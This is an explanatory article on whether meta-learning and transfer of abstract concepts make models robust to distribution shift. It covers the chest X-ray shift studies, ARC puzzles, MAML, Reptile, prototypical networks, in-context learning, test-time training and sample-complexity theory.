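# Meta-learning and the transfer of abstract concepts as a route to robustness under distribution shift

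## Distribution shift, tasks and the idea of learning across tasks

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. Models that do well in testing often do worse under such a shift. Meta-learning is one of many proposed remedies. It trains a model on many separate learning problems, with the explicit aim of making it learn new ones quickly and well. Researchers hope that the model will pick up abstract concepts, meaning rules or relations that hold across many surface forms, and that these will still work when conditions change. Others argue that ordinary training with more data and larger models gives at least as much robustness.

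### A classifier at a new hospital

One well-documented case comes from medical imaging. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive X-ray above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

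Differences in how common pneumonia was at the two hospitals explain much of this result. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A model could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well just by identifying the hospital, and a trivial model that ranked images by hospital alone reached 0.861 on the pooled test. A separate network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from each, helped by details such as the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

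To check whether the pneumonia network exploited this, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on X-rays from the two training hospitals and 0.732 on those from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals' X-rays and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. The Indiana scores are rough because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the direction of the change is hard to explain any other way.

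The original drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is a little misleading, though, because the higher score came from pooling the home hospitals. On each home hospital separately, the same network scored only 0.805 and 0.733, so it did about as well in Indiana as it did within any one hospital.

Distribution shift remains a problem, though it doesn't always harm every measure of performance. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from Stanford, keeping the flagging thresholds set for NIH. For edema, an excess of fluid in the lungs, one network's sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) fell from 0.424 to 0.008, and the other network flagged no true cases. The first network still ranked edema cases above the rest with an AUC of 0.83, so it had kept most of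 the relevant information, but its threshold no longer suited the data. On X-rays from Hanoi, average ranking performance improved, probably because the labels there were cleaner.

### What can shift

Write x for an input, such as an X-ray, and y for the correct answer, such as "pneumonia". The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing of input and answer, and it splits in two ways:

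p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

Here p(x) describes which inputs occur, and p(y | x) describes which answer is right for a given input. Distribution shift means that p(x, y) differs between training and use. Test data from the changed distribution are called out-of-distribution. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by the factor that changes.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays put. A new scanner may produce images with different brightness and contrast, which are the features that *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses to illustrate this kind of shift. The pictures look different, but the same lungs still count as diseased. In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays put: a ward takes in more pneumonia patients, and pneumonia looks as it always did. Concept shift,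 or concept drift, is a change in p(y | x) itself. The X-ray data contain an example of this too. The labelling software for Mount Sinai marked an X-ray positive whenever the radiologist's report raised the disease as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites, so the same image could be positive in one dataset and negative in another. (The "concept" in "concept shift" is only the mapping from inputs to labels. It has no connection with abstract concepts in the sense used here.)

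In practice, these shifts tend to occur together. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) considers a model that outlines lesions in the brain's white matter and does badly at a new hospital. The scanner, the patients or the way radiologists annotate scans may differ, and a single accuracy figure does not show which is responsible.

According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the inputs dominate in computer vision, because people label pictures consistently, while changes in p(y | x) are common in tabular data, where important variables are often missing. When p(y | x) changes, the training data may reveal little about the new setting. A concept that holds across conditions is useful when the inputs change but the right answer for a given input stays the same. If that answer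 has changed, no concept learned from the old data will reveal it, and the model needs some information from the new setting.

### Tasks, domains and what counts as new

A task is one learning problem with its own data and its own correct answers, such as telling five bird species apart. A domain is one source or condition of data for the same task: one hospital, one camera, photographs as opposed to sketches. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, treat each domain d as a distribution P_d over examples. The training data are then a weighted mixture,

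P_train = Σ_d q_d P_d

where q_d is the share of domain d. In one of their datasets the domains are 323 wildlife cameras, and a model has to name the animal in photographs from cameras that contributed nothing to training. Alternatively the domains stay the same and only the shares change, which can expose poor performance on a group that was rare in the training data. Koh and colleagues call this subpopulation shift.

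Meta-learning adds a level above this. Tasks come from a task distribution p(T), and each task T has its own data distribution p_T(x, y). Within a task, the model learns from the support examples and is then scored on the query examples. If the task is to distinguish five bird species given one labelled photograph of each, those five photographs are the support examples and any further photographs are the query examples.

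These terms let us separate three situations that are all called generalizing to something new. In the first, a pneumonia model is used in a new domain, such as Indiana. The question is the same as before, and no Indiana data were available for training. Research on this problem is called domain generalization.

In few-shot learning, a bird classifier might train on hundreds of small sets of species and then receive five labelled photographs of species it has not seen. These photographs provide examples of correct answers. The classes are new, but the task comes from the same distribution p(T) as the training tasks, so there is no shift at the level of tasks.

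Finally, suppose the same classifier receives a few labelled X-rays or a puzzle about counting. It still has support examples, but the task comes from a distribution unlike that of its training tasks. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* that shifts in the task distribution tend to weaken meta-learners, particularly when designers created the training tasks by hand or from simple assumptions that leave out critical scenarios.

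Success in one of these situations is weak evidence of success in the others. A model may learn to recognise new birds from five photographs and still fail in Indiana, where it has no labelled examples. It may also fail on X-rays because it learned little in practice beyond how to compare birds.

### An abstract concept in a grid puzzle

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, offers a compact way to see what an abstract concept is. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, one hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a test grid. When language models attempt these puzzles as text, digits stand for the colours. Here is a small puzzle in that format, with 0 as the empty background:

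```
PAIR 1                PAIR 2                TEST INPUT
2 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 5 0 0    0 0 0 0    7 7 7 7
0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0
3 3 3 0 →  3 3 3 0    6 6 6 6 →  6 6 6 6    0 8 0 0
0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0
0 4 0 0    0 0 0 0    1 1 0 0    0 0 0 0    2 2 0 0
```

The puzzle is a task, the two pairs are its support examples, and the test grid is its query example. The intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, which leaves the single 8 in the test grid. But "remove the two smallest objects" also fits both pairs. On the test grid, that rule removes the 8 and the pair of 2s and wrongly leaves the row of 7s.

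Models do make this mistake. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked people and AI models to state their rule as well as draw the answer. On a puzzle with the same intended rule, a human participant wrote "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that encoded the colour, and deleting the first two. That rule fits every pair, but the colour numbers were arbitrary codes and the rule produced a wrong test grid. On another puzzle, where the answer was the colour in the middle of a row, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 stated a rule about how often each colour number occurred and happened to get the right grid, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the solver used the intended concept.

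Such rules are called shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the training distribution and fails on data from a different one. In the paper's demonstration, a simple network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with that arrangement but dropped to guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned location rather than shape. Shape, location and even the number of white pixels all gave the right answers in training, so nothing in the training pictures identified shape as the intended feature.

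*Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract* (2023) proposes transfer as the criterion for telling an abstract concept from a shortcut. An abstract concept carries over between tasks, whereas a surface pattern belongs to the particulars of one task, such as its vocabulary. Suppose tasks A and B rest on the same concepts but share no surface instances. If a model trained on A and then on B does better at B than a model trained only on B, it has carried something over from A, and this cannot be a surface pattern because the tasks were constructed to have no surface instances in common.

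*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) applies the same idea to puzzles in the ARC format, with ten tasks for each of 16 concepts. In one task on "sameness", the solver keeps only the objects that share a shape. In another, it keeps lines with the same orientation, and in a third, it copies both halves of a grid if they are identical and only the left half if they are not. A solver could get one of these right through some trick, but if it gets most of them right, it probably understands sameness.

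*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes abstraction within a task, which means finding the rule that its few examples share, from abstraction across tasks, which means finding a concept that different rules share. For example, recolouring the lines inside a container and deleting the dots between two lines are different rules, but both depend on whether something lies inside something else. Meta-learning needs abstraction across tasks because the rule of one task is of no use in the next.

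### From learning to learn to robustness

The idea of learning to learn goes back at least to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis in Munich took evolution as a model of one learning process producing another. Evolution shapes the genes, which encode the learning procedure that each individual's brain runs. By 1998 the subject had a book, *Learning to Learn*, edited by Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt, with chapters on theory and on learning several tasks at once. This work aimed mainly to make learning more flexible and efficient. The claim that learning across tasks also makes models robust under distribution shift goes further. It depends on training across tasks yielding abstract concepts, on these concepts transferring to new tasks and conditions, and on that transfer making the model robust.

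Training on many tasks might teach a model abstract concepts because accidental cues differ from task to task. A metal token in the corner of an image may predict the answer in one task but not the next, while "inside" or "same" remains useful. But training across tasks can discourage reliance only on cues that vary. Adding data can also create a shortcut, as happened with the pneumonia network when the second hospital's images differed in both appearance and disease rate. What the tasks share and how they differ may therefore matter more than how many there are. A fair test would give two models the same data and computing power, train one task by task and the other on everything pooled, and then evaluate both on many tasks that share a concept. The models' stated rules and internal activity could also help show whether training across tasks teaches abstract concepts.

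Transfer is easier to measure, by comparing a model trained on task A and then task B with a model trained on B alone. Even if the first model does better on B, training on A may only have made it familiar with the format. The experiment therefore needs a control task that has the same format as A but doesn't involve the concept.

The step from transfer to robustness looks like the weakest of the three. At Stanford, the X-ray network could still rank edema cases but missed nearly all of them. Similarly, when Beger and colleagues presented puzzles as images, a substantial share of the models' rules captured the intended concept, but the models still struggled to produce the right grids. A model can evidently keep a concept and fail for some other reason. The relevant evidence for this step is therefore accuracy in new domains, and above all effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift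 beyond what a model's ordinary test accuracy would predict.

There are two versions of the view that scale suffices. In the first, a large and varied training set already contains a great many tasks, so ordinary pretraining (training on a big general pool of data) produces the same abstract concepts and an explicit meta-learning procedure adds nothing. This version is compatible with most of the chain. In the second, abstract concepts aren't needed, because a big enough dataset covers so many conditions that few situations in use are really new. Some evidence favours scale. On the puzzles of Mondorf and colleagues, the larger of two models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family got about 63% right and the smaller 33%. Geirhos and colleagues argued the opposite in 2020, writing that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude. But they were judging from much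 smaller models than today's, and the language models they discussed were BERT and GPT-2.

Comparisons across many models can help decide between these positions. If meta-trained models do no better under shift than ordinary models with the same accuracy on the training distribution, meta-training has not improved robustness. If small models with practice across tasks handle new combinations that much larger ordinary models get wrong, scale alone is not enough. If large ordinary models represent the same relation in the same way across tasks that look nothing alike, they have learned abstract concepts, and meta-learning is only one way to learn them.

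## How models learn new tasks from a few examples

A bird classifier given one labelled photograph of each of five new species must combine them with what it learned from earlier species. Explicit methods do this by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Implicit methods leave the weights alone, so the photographs affect only the activations, the temporary values the network computes as it runs. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, describe both with one formula. A context c, here the five photographs, determines parameters θ(c), and the model predicts with f(x; θ(c)). They prove that explicit and implicit adaptation reduce to the same kind of regression, but only for squared error, a linear output layer and fixed features. For real networks, the choice of method matters because it determines what a model needs from a new task before it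 can be useful on that task.

### MAML: learning where to start

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. A loss L(θ) measures how wrong the model is when its weights are θ, and the gradient ∇L(θ) gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Five photographs are far too few to train a network from random weights, because the network would memorise them.

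Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, looks for better initial weights. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, wanted weights from which one or a few gradient steps on a handful of examples would produce a good model for a new task. Their training procedure has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the model takes a training task i and makes a gradient step on its support examples:

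θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ,support(θ)

Here α is the size of the step. The procedure then measures how well the adapted weights θᵢ′ do on the task's query examples. In the outer loop, it adds up these query losses over a batch of tasks and changes the original weights so as to lower the total:

θ ← θ − β ∇θ Σᵢ Lᵢ,query(θᵢ′)

After that it discards the adapted weights and draws new tasks. It evaluates the starting weights θ only by how well the model performs after one step of adaptation.

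Second derivatives appear because the outer loop differentiates through the inner step. A small change in θ moves the point from which the inner step sets out, and it also changes the gradient at that point, and with it the step itself. How quickly a gradient changes is a matter of second derivatives. The chain rule gives

∇θ Lquery(θ′) = (I − αH) ∇Lquery(θ′)

where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss at θ. In practice the software never writes out H, which would be enormous, but it does need an extra backward pass through the network. With several inner steps there is one such factor for each step, which makes MAML awkward for tasks that need long adaptation.

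### A worked example with one weight

Take a model with a single weight θ and two tasks, with losses

L₁(θ) = θ²  and  L₂(θ) = 4(θ − 1)²

The best weight θ is 0 for task 1 and 1 for task 2. This example assumes that a task's support and query examples give the same loss. Joint training, which minimizes the sum of the two losses, ends at θ = 0.8, closer to 1 because the same error produces four times as much loss on task 2.

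Now allow one inner step of size 0.1. The gradients are 2θ and 8(θ − 1), so the step does the following:

- On task 1, θ′ = θ − 0.2θ = 0.8θ, and the loss after the step is 0.64θ².
- On task 2, θ′ − 1 = 0.2(θ − 1), and the loss after the step is 0.16(θ − 1)².

The MAML objective is the sum of these two adapted losses. Its derivative, 1.28θ + 0.32(θ − 1), is zero at θ = 0.2. This starting point is closer to task 1's solution because a single step on task 1 covers only 20% of the distance to that solution. Task 2 is steeper, so a step covers 80% of the distance and the model can start farther away.

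| Starting weight | Summed loss before adaptation | Summed loss after one step on each task |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, θ = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.416 |
| MAML, θ = 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.128 |

After the step, the MAML start has less than a third of the loss of the joint start. Before the step, it has more than three times as much. The meta-learned start therefore helps only if examples from the new task are available. A pneumonia model that arrives in Indiana without any labelled Indiana X-rays cannot take the step, and would have to run on the starting weights. (Researchers have adapted meta-learning to unseen domains by simulating them during training, but that changes what the outer loop optimizes.)

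The example also shows that MAML's advantage depends on the new task resembling the old ones. Suppose a third task has the loss (θ − 1)², with the same solution as task 2 but a slope as gentle as task 1's. One step from the MAML start leaves a loss of about 0.41, while one step from the joint start leaves about 0.03. MAML does worse here because its start was chosen for tasks in which a solution near 1 could be reached quickly.

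Both problems shrink with plenty of adaptation. After ten steps on each of the original tasks, the summed loss is below 0.01 from either start. Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026) found a similar pattern in experiments on simulated earthquake signals, reported in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*. Meta-learned starts helped most when data was scarce and networks were small, and ordinary training followed by fine-tuning caught up as the datasets and networks grew.

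### Dropping the second derivatives

The simplest way to reduce MAML's computation is to replace the factor (I − αH) with the identity, which gives first-order MAML. It still takes the gradient at the adapted weights θ′, but applies it directly to the starting weights, as if the inner step did not depend on them. When Finn and colleagues tried this on miniImageNet, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy with five new classes and one example of each was 48.07%, against 48.70% for full MAML, well within the margin of error. Network computation sped up by about a third. They suggested that networks of the type they used are almost linear over short distances, so most second derivatives are close to zero.

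In the one-weight example, by contrast, the second derivatives are 2 and 8, and this difference is the only reason to start near 0. First-order MAML ignores it. Its two gradients after the step are 1.6θ and 1.6(θ − 1), which cancel at θ = 0.5, where the summed loss after adaptation is 0.2. That is worse than MAML's 0.128 but much better than joint training's 0.416.

Reptile, which Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, introduced, goes further. It draws a task, takes k ordinary gradient steps to reach some weights θ̃, and then moves the start part of the way there:

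θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ)

Reptile doesn't require differentiating through the inner loop or dividing a task's data into support and query examples. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) reports that Reptile saves time and memory, but notes that it doesn't optimize directly for fast learning and may do slightly worse than MAML in some settings.

With one inner step (k = 1), Reptile is the same as joint training, and in the worked example it settles at 0.8. With two steps it settles at about 0.73, and as k grows it approaches 0.5, halfway between the two solutions. The difference from joint training comes entirely from taking more than one step in a row on the same task.

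To explain why these methods help a model learn new tasks, Nichol and colleagues expanded the updates of MAML, first-order MAML and Reptile for small steps and found the same two terms in each. The first is the average gradient, which moves the starting weights towards the joint-training solution. The second moves them towards values where gradients from different batches of the same task point in similar directions. A step that lowers the loss on one batch then lowers it on the other too, so the model generalizes within the task. For two inner steps, the weight of the second term relative to the first is 2α in MAML, α in first-order MAML and α/2 in Reptile. The analysis holds only when the inner loop moves the weights a small total distance.

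A toy problem in both papers shows the benefit. Each task is a sine wave with its own height and phase, and the model has to reconstruct the wave from a few points on it. In Nichol and colleagues' version, the waves average out to zero, so joint training can do no better than predict zero everywhere. Networks trained with MAML or Reptile also start by predicting roughly zero, but they soon fit a new wave when given ten points from it. Finn and colleagues found that their network could fill in one half of the range when all its points lay in the other half. It had therefore learned that the curves repeat, a small abstract concept that its predictions before adaptation would not have revealed.

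### Prototypical networks: comparing with class averages

For classification there is a way to adapt without any gradient steps. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, trained a network f to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, such that images of the same class lie close together. To learn a new class, the method averages the embeddings of its support examples. If Sₖ is the set of support examples for class k, the average, or prototype, is

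cₖ = (1/|Sₖ|) Σ f(x), summed over the examples x in Sₖ

The model assigns a query image to the class with the nearest prototype. The probability of class k is proportional to exp(−‖f(x) − cₖ‖²), where ‖f(x) − cₖ‖ is the straight-line distance between the image's embedding f(x) and the class's prototype cₖ.

In a simple example, each embedding has only two numbers. Two photographs of species A have embeddings (1, 0) and (3, 0), so their prototype is (2, 0). Two photographs of species B have embeddings (0, 2) and (0, 4), so their prototype is (0, 3). A new photograph has the embedding (2, 1). Its squared distance is 1 from A's prototype and 8 from B's, so the model gives species A a probability above 99.9%.

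Training across tasks changes only f. It consists of episodes that imitate few-shot tasks. Each episode draws a random subset of the training classes, picks support and query examples for each class, and adjusts f to make the query predictions more accurate. Snell and colleagues found that models did better when training episodes had more classes than test episodes, for example 20 instead of 5. They thought the harder classification forced the network to make finer distinctions.

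After training, f no longer changes. A new species is easy to classify if f already extracts the features that distinguish it. Prototypes for healthy and diseased lungs would be just as quick to compute, but if f was trained only to separate birds, the two prototypes may be nearly identical, because averaging can't recover features that f discards.

### Memory-based meta-learning: adapting with frozen weights

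A network that processes sequences can also take in the support examples one at a time and keep what it learns from them in memory. Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016), in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, trained such a network on Omniglot, a collection of about 1,600 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In each episode, the network saw a sequence of characters from five classes and had to name the class of each. The correct label for each character arrived with the next character, so the network had to guess first and could then store the image with its label in an external memory to look up later.

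Santoro and colleagues shuffled the labels between episodes. A character that was class 3 in one episode might be class 1 in the next, so memorising the pairing in the weights was useless. The same procedure worked in every episode, which was to store each example with its label and compare new images with the stored ones. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on characters it had never seen.

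| Accuracy on the nth appearance of a class | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with external memory | 36.4% | 82.8% | 94.9% | 98.1% |
| Human participants | 34.5% | 57.3% | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Network without memory | 24.4% | 19.6% | 22.8% | 19.5% |

The network without memory stayed close to the 20% accuracy expected from guessing. The network with memory scored 36% even the first time a character appeared, apparently because it could rule out labels that already belonged to other characters. Its accuracy then rose to 98%, which is learning in the ordinary sense, even though its weights did not change.

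In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a small recurrent network on short sequences of coin tosses. Each sequence came from a new coin with an unknown bias, and the network had to predict each toss from the ones before it. If all biases are equally likely, then after n tosses with h heads, the best estimate of the chance of another head is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so three heads in four tosses give 4/6. Nobody programmed this formula into the network, but when Ortega and colleagues plotted its memory states, they found an arrangement much like the table of head and tail counts that the formula needs. For example, "head, tail" and "tail, head" lead to the same state.

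This happens because the network is never told which coin it has. It can lower its average error only by using the tosses so far as evidence, and the best way to use them is Bayes' rule. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states that this result requires a sufficiently expressive network and fully converged training. The predictions are also optimal only for the distribution of tasks used in training. If a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, a predictor that only keeps counts will keep giving each side a chance of about one half, because its training did not include alternating coins.

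Nichol and colleagues saw an advantage for MAML here, because on an unfamiliar task it falls back on gradient descent, which is a sensible way to learn almost anything. The worked example partly supports this. On the unfamiliar third task, the MAML starting point did badly after one step but would reach the right answer with enough steps. The coin predictor has no such fallback. But the further a task is from the training tasks, the more steps, and usually the more examples, gradient descent needs.

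### Pretraining with a new last layer

Meta-learning is worth the extra effort only if it produces better features than ordinary training. The simplest alternative trains a network in the usual way to distinguish all the training classes at once. For a new task, it freezes every layer but the last and fits a new last layer to the support examples. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (2019) describes this baseline, along with a variant that compares directions in the embedding instead of using a standard linear layer.

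The baseline and the prototypical network both put a linear classifier on top of fixed features. Expanding the squared distance in the formula above shows that choosing the nearest prototype is the same as applying a linear layer with weights 2cₖ and offset −‖cₖ‖². The baseline fits its classifier instead of computing it by averaging examples. The main difference, though, is that the baseline learns its features from one big classification problem instead of through few-shot episodes. Comparing the two methods is therefore a fairly direct test of whether training on few-shot tasks helps. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, reported that the baseline beat the leading few-shot methods of the time.

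### In-context learning in large language models

Large language models made the memory-based approach the most widely used, although nobody set up few-shot episodes to train them. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge collection of text. They then gave it prompts that typically contained 10 to 100 solved examples of a task, such as English phrases with their French translations, followed by one unsolved case. The model continued the text, and its weights did not change.

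Language models learn to infer a task from examples much as the coin network learned to infer the bias. Many documents contain a task that repeats, such as a column of sums, a glossary or a list of questions with answers. A model predicts the next entry better if it infers the task from earlier entries, so training reinforces this inference. Pretraining is the outer loop, which adjusts the weights, and processing the prompt is the inner loop, which changes only activations. Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 in these terms and called the inner loop "in-context learning". *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) also treats memory-based meta-learning as a possible explanation of in-context learning with frozen weights.

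Unlike tasks designed for meta-learning, the tasks in GPT-3's training data came about by accident. In-context learning counts as memory-based meta-learning because of how it works, even though no one trained the model for it. So when a large pretrained model adapts well from a few examples, the result fits the arguments for learning across tasks and for scale equally well.

The examples may also contribute less new information to GPT-3. Santoro and colleagues shuffled their labels, so their network could only learn them from the episode. GPT-3 had already learned plenty of French in training, so the examples may just have indicated that the task was translation. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The examples can't have taught it the answers to other trivia questions, so most of the gain must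 come from showing what sort of answer was expected. Brown and colleagues deliberately used "meta-learning" for both learning a task from scratch and recognising a familiar one. They also tested tasks that depend more on learning something new, such as using an invented word correctly after a single definition, and GPT-3 showed some skill at those.

Recognising a task is less useful for robustness than learning a new one, since it helps only with tasks that pretraining has covered. It can be hard to tell from a result which ability a model used. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that the inner loop can have quite different properties from the outer one, including a different learning rate and different biases about which rules are plausible. A problem may be new to the inner loop, because nothing like it occurred earlier in the prompt, even though the model practised many problems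 of that kind in the outer loop.

Brown and colleagues gave one reason to expect a model to be more robust when it learns from examples in a prompt than when it is fine-tuned. A large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can easily pick up accidental correlations in it, much as the pneumonia network learned to recognize the hospital. A few examples in a prompt don't change the weights, so the model has less opportunity to do this. At the time, fine-tuned models still scored far higher on most benchmarks.

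### Test-time training

Test-time training briefly updates a model's weights on a task's examples before the model answers that task. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) applies it to language models on ARC puzzles. To get more training examples from a puzzle's few solved pairs, the method hides the answer of one pair, puts the other pairs in the prompt, and trains the model to produce the hidden grid. It does this with each pair in turn, then repeats the process with rotated, mirrored and recoloured versions of the puzzle, for up to 250 training examples. The updates go into a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter, while the original weights stay fixed. The method trains a new adapter for each puzzle and discards it after the model answers.

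On a sample of 80 puzzles, test-time training made a model with one billion weights about six times as accurate as the same model without it, even though both versions had already practised on artificial puzzles of the same type. The model solved 38% fewer puzzles when it trained on single pairs without the others in the prompt, and 55% fewer when it trained without the rotations and recolourings. A model with eight billion weights reached 53.0% on ARC's public validation set using this method. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, the method raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) called test-time training a dominant approach among language-model entries to the ARC competition.

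In MAML's terms, this test-time training is an inner loop that starts from pretrained and fine-tuned weights, with no outer loop to prepare them for it. How much the starting point matters varies a good deal. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) compared two small networks, VARC with 18 million weights and TRM with 7 million, under 20 combinations of pretraining and test-time training. TRM solved at most 19.6% of the 400 test puzzles without pretraining and 37.5% with it. VARC solved 35.5% without pretraining and at most 40.0% with it, so it learned most of what it needed from the few pairs in each puzzle and their transformed copies. Success at ARC through test-time training is therefore weak evidence that a concept has transferred from earlier tasks, unless it is compared with a run without those tasks. Each figure comes from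 a single run, so the small differences mean little, but TRM's gain of 18 points is too large to be chance.

In their experiment, increasing the number of training presentations per puzzle about twentyfold improved accuracy in every comparison, by a median of 6.1 points for VARC and 5.4 for TRM. It also increased the time per puzzle on one high-end graphics processor from 1.5–3 minutes to 22–30 minutes. Unlike pretraining, this training has to be repeated for every new task.

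The name "test-time training" also covers other methods. In earlier work on images, Sun and colleagues (2020) updated a network on the test input alone, by giving it an auxiliary problem that needs no labels. That version could run on unlabelled X-rays from Indiana. More recently, people have also used the name for language models that change some of their weights while reading a long text, again without labels. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these "fast weights", which serve as a memory for one text, from pretrained weights that are updated on a task's labels.

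*In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) turns an existing part of each layer into fast weights, so developers don't have to retrain the model from scratch. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) used a related method to improve four released models by 2.9 to 4.1 points on a test of long-text abilities. *Select-TTT* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that the in-place method's benefit largely vanished on realistic questions about long web texts, and recovered some of it by concentrating the updates on passages relevant to the question. These methods help a model retain what it has read, which is different from learning a new task.

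The table compares what the main methods require for a new task after training. The first row is an ordinary model that does not adapt, the only option listed that works without any information about the new task.

| Method | Labelled examples of the new task | Weight updates | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, used as it is | None | None | None |
| MAML, first-order MAML, Reptile | A few | Yes, usually throughout the network | One or more gradient steps |
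| Prototypical network | A few per class | None | One pass over the examples, then averaging |
| Memory-based meta-learning | A few, read in sequence | None | One pass over the examples |
| Pretraining with a new last layer | A few per class | Last layer only | One pass over the examples, then fitting a small classifier |
| In-context learning | Usually a few to about 100; sometimes an instruction is enough | None | A longer prompt to process |
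| Test-time training on solved examples | A few, often multiplied by transformations | Yes, temporary | Many gradient steps; minutes per puzzle on ARC, even for small networks |

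## Theory and synthetic tests of when learning across tasks helps

MAML and the coin predictor both did badly on tasks unlike their training tasks. Learning theory explains these failures and gives conditions under which experience with earlier tasks helps with a new one. Researchers have tested the theory on artificial tasks because they can calculate the best possible prediction for these tasks and compare a trained network's prediction with it.

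### Why related tasks save examples

Suppose each task is to predict a number from 1,000 features, and the right answer is always a weighted sum of them. Learning one such task from scratch takes about 1,000 examples, one for each unknown weight. Suppose also that the same 10 combinations of features are all that matter in every task, and that tasks differ only in the weight each combination gets. A learner that already knows the combinations needs only about 10 examples of a new task.

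It has to get the combinations from earlier tasks. With d features, k combinations and n tasks, there are dk numbers that all the tasks share and another k for each task. Together the tasks must supply about dk + nk examples, which comes to

k + dk/n examples per task.

The number of examples needed per task falls from 110 with 100 tasks to 20 with 1,000 tasks. Jonathan Baxter made an argument of this kind in 2000 for general classes of models, treating the tasks as a random sample from a fixed population. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) credits Du and colleagues with a 2020 proof that a shared linear representation reduces the number of examples a new task requires.

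The saving disappears if the new task depends on an eleventh combination, because a learner that has settled on ten features can't represent that task no matter how many examples it gets.

In practice, error on new tasks keeps falling as pretraining data grows. Fukuchi and colleagues argue that earlier theory did not explain this, because the error rates it established for new tasks did not depend on the amount of pretraining data. Their own method estimates how complex a model each training domain would need on top of a given set of features. It then picks the features for which the most demanding domain needs the simplest model. If each domain supplies M examples and the new task supplies q, the error on the new task shrinks at least about as fast as

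(q / ln q)^(−β* + c/(ln M)^γ)

Here β* is the best exponent that any set of features could achieve across the whole population, and c and γ are positive constants. More pretraining data moves the exponent towards β*, but slowly. Even in the best case the theory allows, γ = 1, going from a million to a trillion examples per domain only halves the gap between the exponent and β*.

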